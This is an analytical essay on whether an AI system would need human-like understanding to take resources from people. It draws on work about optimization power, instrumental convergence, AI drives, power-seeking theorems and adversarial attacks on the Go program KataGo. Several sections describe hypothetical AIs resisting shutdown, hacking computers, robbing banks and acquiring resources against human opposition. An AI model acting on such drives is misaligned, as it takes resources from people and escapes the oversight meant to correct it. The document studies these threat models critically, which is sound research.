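# Does an AI Need Human-Like Understanding to Take Control of Resources from People?

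## What does the question ask?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how much a machine would have to understand before it could take control of money, energy, land or institutions from people. Some argue that a machine that cannot reason about philosophy, appreciate beauty or grasp meaning as people do could never take control of them. Others answer that the machine only needs to be good at reaching goals, whatever those goals are and whatever other abilities it lacks. They disagree partly because both sides use "understanding" and "intelligence" to refer to several different abilities at once.

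Suppose a company builds an AI system and gives it one instruction, to increase the company's bank balance. The system has no view on justice and no taste in music. It comes into conflict with people over computing power that would let it trade faster but that a hospital also needs. An appeal to fairness would not move it, but that is because of what it pursues, and we can infer little from it about who would end up with the computers. The system would be in far more trouble if it didn't know that a bank can freeze an account, that people who notice missing money call the police, or that somebody can switch off its server. All of these gaps are failures of understanding in the everyday sense, but some would hurt its chances much more than others.

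### Optimizers, and a measure in bits

An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well their results score on some goal or measure. The bank-balance system is an optimizer because it picks actions likely to leave the balance higher. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that it is useful to describe something this way when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state. For example, someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue would find it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves.

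Optimization power is how improbable the outcomes a system reaches would be by chance. Yudkowsky's way of measuring it starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes, from best to worst by the system's own goal. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm gives the power in bits:

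optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of a system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the system exerted 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves that fraction, so 10 bits corresponds to one outcome in 1,024 and 20 bits to one in 1,048,576, or about one in a million. If the bank-balance system faced 1,048,576 different and equally likely year-end balances, it exerted 20 bits if it finished with the highest and 19 if it finished with the second highest.

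The last sentence assumed that all outcomes were equally likely, but real bank balances are not, so the measure needs a way to weight the possible outcomes as well as rank them. The 2023 review therefore uses probabilities instead of counting outcomes. It assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action, and calculates how likely the system was to do this well by default. A different default gives a different number. One reader of the review complained that finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so choosing the right default is most of the problem. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The bits are an ideal to reason with, and we shouldn't expect to measure them directly in a working system.

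A second complaint, from a reader's comment on that essay, is that wealth and power also let people reach outcomes that were unlikely beforehand. This bears directly on contests over resources, since a dull firm with a billion dollars can hit targets that a brilliant one with a thousand dollars cannot. Yudkowsky replied that he does not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power. He divides that power by the resources spent and requires that it carry over from one kind of problem to another, so he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Another reader pointed out that without the division, the best optimizer would usually be a program that tries every possibility in turn. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but Yudkowsky still calls it stupid by human standards because it used an entire ecosystem and vast stretches of time.

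The division makes sense for judging minds, but the undivided figure also matters in a contest over resources, because an inefficient system that starts with enough money and hardware may beat an efficient one that starts with nothing.

### Why some authors gave up the word "intelligence"

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) prefer to speak of optimization rather than intelligence for a different reason. They cite psychological research in which laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, socially competent and careful, and see dishonesty as inconsistent with it. On their account, people like intelligence and so assume that whoever has it has other good traits too. Specialists can also make this assumption. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, citing as partial evidence the correlation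 between criminality and lower IQ in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever in human minds and societies produces that correlation.

So they write "machine superoptimizer" where others write "superintelligence", and mean a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever those are, in a wide variety of environments. They deliberately chose a term that doesn't imply honesty, modesty or openness to moral argument. It also doesn't imply sentience, or "understanding" in the philosopher John Searle's sense. Searle argued that a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols does not thereby understand Chinese. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a short glossary entry by Davis, Grognor and greenrd, recommends the phrase in its title for the same reasons.

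Talking about optimization instead of intelligence avoids the bad inference that an AI is harmless because it is "not really intelligent". Yudkowsky points out that if a merely mechanical system breaks into computer networks, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, the victims are dead whatever we call it. But this example depends on the system getting that far. Defining optimization without common sense does not show that a system lacking common sense could exert many bits of optimization in a real economy, where lawyers, auditors and police are trying to stop it. Showing that would take argument and evidence about each capacity.

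The word "intelligence" is still hard to avoid, so two of its uses need separate names. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a given goal. Bostrom (2012) describes it in *The Superintelligent Will* as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. General intelligence is ability across the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Some authors also include reflection on one's own goals, which is why critics charge that the case for AI risk shifts from one sense to the other.

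A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. For the bank-balance system, the balance is a final goal and a faster trading program is an instrumental one. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to build in. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Showing that this would lead to conflict with people requires a separate argument.

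### What "human-like understanding" contains

Human-like understanding is the set of capacities that people bring to a subject. At least seven are worth distinguishing, though they are easy to treat as one because they occur together in healthy adults.

| Capacity | What it is | In the bank-balance case |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the world | Having a world model: information inside the system that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Expecting a very large transfer to set off a fraud check |
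| Common sense | Everyday background knowledge, including what an instruction leaves unsaid | Seeing that the owners would not want the office furniture sold |
| Knowing one's own situation | Knowing what one is, where one runs and who can intervene | Knowing which employee can revoke its password |
| Reflecting on goals | Examining one's goals and asking whether to keep them | Asking whether a higher balance is worth having |
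| Philosophical reasoning | Arguing about justice, knowledge, meaning and the like | Judging whether profit from a legal loophole is deserved |
| Aesthetic appreciation | Finding things beautiful or ugly | Preferring one song to another |
| Felt experience | There being something it is like to be the system | Feeling pleased when the balance rises |

The table's categories are not sharply separated. Forecasting that a judge will call a contract unfair counts as prediction, even though the judge's own reasoning is partly philosophical. Two further terms apply across the categories. Strategic awareness is a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the environment. It combines prediction with knowledge of one's own situation. A frame is the set of considerations that a system treats as relevant to its problem. If a system's frame includes prices but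 leaves out regulators, the system may plan very well and still lose everything because of a court order.

Researchers who ask whether today's systems "understand" mostly mean the abilities tied to prediction. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects examples. The computer scientist Yann LeCun suggests that world models may explain how humans and animals learn as well as they do. Andrew Ng holds that large language models (programs trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word) understand the world to some extent because they build models of it. He adds that there is no widely agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts a system as understanding a target only if its internal model tracks some property of that target systematically, rather than by memorizing it. The target may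 include the system itself, which is roughly what knowing one's own situation requires.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as grasping how the parts of something connect, and divides it into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it links different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the colored bridge in SF" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it also links concepts through facts and keeps track of those facts as they change. It has principled understanding when it replaces a store of memorized facts with a compact rule that generates them. Researchers can look for all three inside a machine without first deciding whether it feels anything. These may well be the parts of understanding that matter most to an optimizer, but none of these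 accounts was written to predict who would win a struggle over money or land.

The same caution applies to a broader list from Google DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They judge a system by what it can accomplish, not by how it does so, and think some aspects of human cognition likely do not matter for artificial systems. Their list is meant to cover the breadth of human intelligence, but it has no separate heading for aesthetic appreciation, philosophical reasoning or felt experience. This does not show that the three are useless, and philosophical reasoning may be covered by the reasoning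 faculty.

### Three distinctions

An AI with a narrow goal need not have narrow competence, though people often assume it does. A narrow goal is a final goal that concerns few features of the world. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximizing the number of paperclips. Narrow competence is skill confined to one domain, such as chess or improving the shape of a wing inside a flight simulator. The chess program has both. The bank-balance system's goal concerns a single number, but to pursue it well the system might have to learn tax law, software engineering and the habits of its competitors. Someone who objects that a paperclip maximizer would be too stupid to threaten anyone may be inferring narrow competence from its narrow goal.

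Another distinction is between what a system needs in order to take control of resources and what systems trained on human text happen to have. Language models form concepts during training because these help them predict the next word. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers who looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet identified millions of such internal features, including some for emotional expressions. If a system of this sort took control of resources, it would probably have absorbed a great deal of human culture, including ideas about justice and music, but that would not show that it needed them to succeed. Conversely, even if success does not strictly require some capacity, the first systems able to succeed may have it, and it could affect what they do.

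The last distinction is between causing damage and taking control. Control of resources is the effective power to decide how money, computing power, energy, materials and institutions are used. If the bank-balance system corrupts the bank's records, it does harm, perhaps a lot, but the bank restores a backup and the system controls nothing it did not control before. To take the money and keep it, the system would have to get past the bank's checks, then the owners' lawyers, then new measures from regulators, and its opponents would learn from each attempt.

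The measure in bits suggests why damage is usually easier than control. Yudkowsky notes that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms make a car, and the same is largely true of a firm's accounts or a power grid. Far more arrangements are broken than working, so "broken" is a large target. Good defences can shrink that target by making ruin improbable by default, but a saboteur needs to beat them only once. His example of a machine that exterminates humanity doesn't fit this contrast well, because it leaves no opponents to respond. Where people survive and fight back, evidence that a system can wreck something is weak evidence that it could keep control of it.

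## Can a system beat people at something it does not understand?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player. He thought programs that could beat anyone might come along, but they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, so one might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." On this view, a program could not play chess that well without also having much of the rest of human-like understanding.

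IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, although it could not talk about anything. The result surprised specialists too. McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that a year earlier he had told his students computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After Kasparov won an earlier match in February 1996, Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine could not learn or form abstractions. It had no concept of a strategy or a fork (an attack on two pieces at once), and it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce the next move, but its moves were extraordinarily good.

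### How Deep Blue and AlphaZero chose their moves

Deep Blue searched ahead through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, evaluating about 200 million possible moves a second. It could rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stopped at some depth and scored the position there with a formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the standard design, which Deep Blue shared with later chess programs. Experts pick features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and each feature gets a weight. The program adds up the weighted features to score the position. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring option on its turns and the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one on theirs, and plays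 the move with the highest resulting score.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Its win arguably also relied on people's understanding of chess, because grandmasters had told its builders what mattered in a position. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a better test because its builders gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

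AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of the final result, *v*. A search then simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried, and AlphaZero plays a move that the search returned to often. The network starts with random settings and learns only from games against itself. When a game ends, the rules give the result, *z*, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's settings, *θ*, to make this quantity smaller:

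loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the actual one. The second moves the network's first guess towards π, the spread of moves that the search produced after more computation. The last term keeps the settings from growing too large. A better first guess improves the next search, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

After four hours of this training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program of the older design. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72. It needed to examine only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. During training, it also rediscovered the openings that human players use most. The same algorithm learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, and according to *Learning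 to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess copy has narrow competence and can play only chess.

Hofstadter's prediction therefore failed, and he said so early. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story about the 1996 match, he conceded that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". His interest was always in how people think, and years later, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asked what anyone could learn about Kasparov's play from Deep Blue's. The answer may well be nothing, but Kasparov still lost the 1997 match. A contest over money or land would also have winners and losers, whether or not it taught anybody about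 the mind.

AlphaZero did need a lot of knowledge about chess. Its network predicts who will win from a given position, and if those predictions were poor, its search would explore too many bad moves. Of the capacities in the table above, it had only prediction, and only within its domain. The games therefore show that a system can win without the full set of human capacities, but they don't show how much prediction a wider contest would take.

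### Searle's argument from consciousness

Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, thought that Deep Blue's win had no bearing on intelligence. The 1996 story also quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, who was willing to say that Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognize and discard useless lines of play. Searle scoffed and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. He said that you have to be conscious to have human intelligence.

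Searle applied the same idea to the dangers of AI in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argues that computation exists only relative to an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a reader's summary, gives his example of a machine that adds 2 and 2 and puts out 4, which means nothing until a person interprets it. Searle concludes that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own. He therefore sees no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard's 2014 *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*).

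Searle found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight, and he granted that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aircraft or wins at chess is conscious. But he argued that a *malicious* superintelligence needs real malice, which requires consciousness. If he is right, the bank-balance system doesn't hate or want anything. His premises still don't rule out its taking the hospital's computing power, and the hospital would lose its computers whether or not the system had any malice.

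In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a program that you have analysed and predict will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. He says that learning the program will also be conscious should not change your prediction at all. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a reader's summary of the book, says its chief worry is machines that achieve exactly the goals we set them, and a machine can do that without feeling anything.

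In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines his subject by performance, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He deliberately takes no position on whether such an intellect would have experiences, though he allows that the answer might matter a great deal for moral questions. His topic is what would bring such a system about and what would follow from it.

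I think Russell's reply shows that felt experience is not a separate requirement. If consciousness turned out to be necessary for an ability that winning requires, such as learning quickly in unfamiliar situations, a machine without that ability would fail in ways that an analysis of the program could find. The prediction would then rest on the missing ability rather than on consciousness. But the reply assumes that we have already done the analysis. People who cannot read a program that closely might reasonably treat signs of consciousness as a clue to how it will behave.

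Russell's example shows much less about missing knowledge than about missing consciousness, because he assumes that the program's plan works. Critics who say that a machine without common sense could never form such a plan are disputing that assumption, and they can accept everything he says about consciousness. To tell which missing capacities matter, we can ask whether the contest with people would ever test them. Turing (1950) reasoned this way in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, because the conditions of his game made those disabilities irrelevant.

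Searle's philosophy of society suggests a better objection than the one he made. He held that some facts, such as whether someone has a job or the title of emeritus professor, depend on human institutions (Quillette, 2025). Facts about money and ownership do too. A machine could hold money only as long as people kept accepting its payments, and this is a serious obstacle. To overcome it, the machine would have to predict what people will accept and perhaps influence them, but it is hard to see why it would have to feel anything.

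### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called skill like Deep Blue's "competence without comprehension", and his main example was natural selection. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, and the variants that leave more copies become common. Over enough time, this produces eyes and wings, although nothing in the process represents an eye or knows what seeing is for. Dennett thought Turing had made the same discovery about arithmetic, since a computer can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

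One of his examples is a contest over resources. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. There is a good reason for this behavior, but neither the chick nor anything else in the cuckoo's evolutionary history had to know it.

Natural selection has two large weaknesses as a model for an AI that takes resources from people. It is slow, as Yudkowsky complained, because it works only through births and deaths. It also has no foresight, so it cannot favor a worse design now for the sake of a better one later, or adapt organisms to a threat that none of them has met. The cuckoo's trick works on warblers, but a person who wanted to save the warbler's eggs could put them back the same day. Bacteria do better against people because they breed so fast and in such numbers, and they evolved resistance to penicillin within a few years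 of its wide use.

AlphaZero shows that an artificial optimizer can escape both weaknesses, at least in a game. It learned chess in hours, and its search compares possible future positions before it moves. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and that creatures build it up out of competences, so on his view it matters less than it might seem whether we say AlphaZero comprehends chess. A machine with enough of the right competences would comprehend to some degree. It is more useful to ask which competences a particular machine lacks and how an opponent could exploit their absence.

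### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Researchers have answered this question for KataGo, a very strong Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, and was the strongest publicly available Go player when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

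The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and learned only from its own moves. It could run any position through KataGo's network to see what KataGo would probably do, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

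A game of Go ends when both players pass. One adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Winning this way looks like a technicality, so the team forbade KataGo to pass too early and trained another adversary.

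This adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. Search helped KataGo only a little. KataGo's strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the number of continuations the program simulates before each move. The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at that level. At ten million visits, when KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

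The adversary is a bad Go player that human amateurs can beat, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

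KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and attackers beat all of them. The first was to have newer KataGo networks practise on many more ring positions. The second was to put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a new exploit and the defender learned to stop it. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type.

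| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
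| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training also protected KataGo against any fixed attack with little compute, but it failed against opponents that kept adapting. Most of their successful attacks were new versions of the ring. In one that was not, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

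These results, which run to 2024, are the best evidence I know of against the idea that enough skill makes understanding unnecessary. Beginners know the capture rule and can apply it to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo had played an enormous number of games without learning to do this reliably. Its developer suspected that the network had learned a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, KataGo lacked principled understanding here, because it had learned something that usually agreed with the rule instead of the rule itself. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should also have favoured the machine. KataGo's average play is far stronger than ours, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and practising Go already means practising against an opponent.

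Still, people could not count on beating an AI this way in a fight over resources. The attackers had an unchanging copy of KataGo to practise on, could lose as many games as they liked, and used about 14% as much computing power on the ring adversary as had gone into KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. The hospital that wants its computers back would not have a copy of the dangerous system to practise on, though the company that built the system could.

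The adversary understood less about Go than KataGo or even a human amateur did, but it won by finding one thing KataGo got wrong. An AI might beat people in the same way, through a gap in a bank's procedures or in a regulator's attention, while knowing less than they do about nearly everything else. Davis described a person doing this in 1996, when he credited Kasparov's win over Deep Blue to his ability to step outside the game, find the program's weaknesses and exploit them. He also allowed that a later program might overcome that advantage within a chess match, and one did in 1997.

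### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Both Go papers call KataGo superhuman, a word the philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects for machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls a public exchange with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that "superhuman" means human but more so, like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flies. People don't call aeroplanes superhuman, and if doing some task faster were enough, Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War, would already have been superhuman. She worries that people who use the word this way will come to see themselves as slow machines for completing tasks, and will stop valuing play, art and care because these have no score.

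This is a good objection to the word, but a machine could still win even if the objection is right. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unreliable systems into critical infrastructure is dangerous, and that governing them is urgent. Her claim that today's systems have no sense of their place and role in the world does bear on who would win. If she means that they don't experience their place and role, Russell's reply applies. If she means that they lack accurate information about their own situation, that would be a serious handicap, and researchers can test for it.

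The KataGo results are another reason to use the word "superhuman" carefully. In those papers, it describes how well KataGo plays against ordinary opponents, and KataGo was still superhuman in that sense when it lost 97% of its games against an amateurish program.

### What a board game supplies

Chess and Go are easy cases for a machine because the game supplies much of what it would otherwise have to learn. The rules specify exactly which position follows each move, so AlphaZero starts with a perfect model of its whole environment. The bank-balance system would have to learn how banks, courts and customers respond to what it does. According to one theorem, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions.

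The rules of the game also specify every legal move for both sides. None of these moves lets AlphaZero acquire more computers, as some authors imagine a Go program doing, or lets its opponent unplug it. In a dispute over the hospital's computers, the owners, the hospital and the courts can all do things that nobody has listed, and they can change the rules once they see that they are losing.

Games also give clear feedback. Every finished game is immediately and indisputably a win, a draw or a loss, and AlphaZero could play millions of them to learn what leads to each result. A firm cannot learn the warning signs of bankruptcy by repeatedly going bankrupt. The bank-balance system can track its balance, but the balance may rise for months before a judge decides that the money belongs to somebody else.

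Searle made part of this point in 1996, when he told the Times that chess is mathematically trivial because the players have perfect information, and that it is "not like football or war". I find that argument stronger than the one from consciousness, but hidden information alone has not stopped programs from beating people. Wang and colleagues cite a program that beat professional poker players, who hide their cards. Poker still has fixed rules, a short list of legal bets and a result that can be counted in chips.

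## Why would a narrow goal lead to a contest over resources?

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a machine built to make paperclips could end up in a contest with people, because people control resources that would help it make more paperclips. This could happen even though the machine's goal doesn't mention people and, unlike a chess program, it has no built-in opponent.

### Omohundro's chess robot

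Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot whose one goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It takes whichever action it expects to produce the most wins. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also runs on computing power and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both. It could do so by breaking into computers or robbing banks. Concern for the victims might deter a human robber, but the robot's goal gives no negative weight to harming anyone. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives"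 and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the part about unplugging, while some adults in his audiences argued heatedly against it. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises the reasonable objection that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. More computing power lets the program search more of that space, but doesn't let it consider strategies outside it.

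This is true of Deep Blue and AlphaZero, since nothing in a chess position represents a power cable. Omohundro's robot is different because its goal concerns games won in the world, and it can predict that it would win fewer if it were unplugged. His argument therefore applies only to systems whose model of the world includes their own hardware and the people who control it. The bank-balance system might well be one, because its job requires dealing with banks, customers and computer suppliers.

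### The paperclip maximizer, and why it wouldn't stop

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has a single final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. One more paperclip is always an improvement by this standard. Making paperclips takes matter, energy and space, and planning how to make them takes computing power. People own or use much of what is within reach, and they might switch the machine off. Its goal gives it no reason to leave people's resources alone unless taking them would mean fewer paperclips. So it will try to take them if it expects to end up with more paperclips that way.

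An AI doesn't have to hate anyone or enjoy owning things to compete with people for resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. This doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that whether extra resources become valuable to a system depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

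Bostrom argues that a machine could keep finding uses for resources beyond the computers it runs on, because advanced technology could turn basic resources into almost anything. This would be true even if the machine had no social life, whereas people often accumulate wealth to gain status, friends or mates. Extra computers would let the machine think faster and for longer, and extra materials could go into backups and defences. Expanding would also become easier. Once the machine could build a space probe that copies itself, it would need to build only one to get the resources of many star systems.

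Even a machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to protect that region and calculate how best to arrange it. Each additional resource might help less than the one before, but the machine would keep acquiring more as long as the benefit of the next one outweighed the drawbacks of getting it.

Bostrom makes his strongest claims about a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He says that an agent without easy ways to expand may often find expansion not worth the resources it would take, and that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. These limits matter here because a system in a contest with people still has opposition. It might do better by trading with them and obeying their laws. Bostrom warns that a machine would behave this way only while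 it served its goal, and would turn on people once it expected to gain more from destroying them than from cooperating.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, suppose an agent can either stay in state A permanently or go through a door and choose one of nine other states to stay in. Going through the door carries no penalty. We draw a reward for each of the ten states independently and at random from the same continuous range. The agent knows the rewards and chooses the state with the highest one.

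The door is the better choice unless A has the highest reward of the ten. Each state is equally likely to have it, so the door is better nine times in ten. If we swap any ten different rewards among the states in every possible way, the highest lands on A in one tenth of the arrangements and behind the door in the rest. We can predict that the agent will probably use the door without knowing its goal.

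Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for larger networks of states, through which an agent moves while collecting rewards. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents a simplified version. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it visits, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. The power of a state *s* measures how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

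power of *s* = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total from *s* − reward of *s*)

The formula subtracts the reward for being in *s* now because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that, after we relabel some states, the agent can do from state *s* everything it can do from state *t*. The theorem shows that, among all the ways of swapping the rewards, at least as many make *s* more powerful than *t* as make *t* more powerful than *s*. A companion result shows that, when two actions lead to separate regions, the one that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, like A in the small case, so an optimal agent avoids it for most rewards.

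The result applies to optimal agents, which always find the best course of action for their rewards. Trained systems often don't. KataGo, for example, failed to stop amateurs from capturing its rings of stones. "Most" refers to ways of assigning rewards to states, with every swap counting equally, and nobody derived it from the goals that training produces. The theorem also doesn't show that agents will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

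### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusions that people draw from it. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

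Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence says that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), and that this implies many agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad thinks that later writers often make the same leap, and he offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A prediction of catastrophe needs the stronger claim that agents would pursue these things far enough to permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum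 and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither side offers a test of this.

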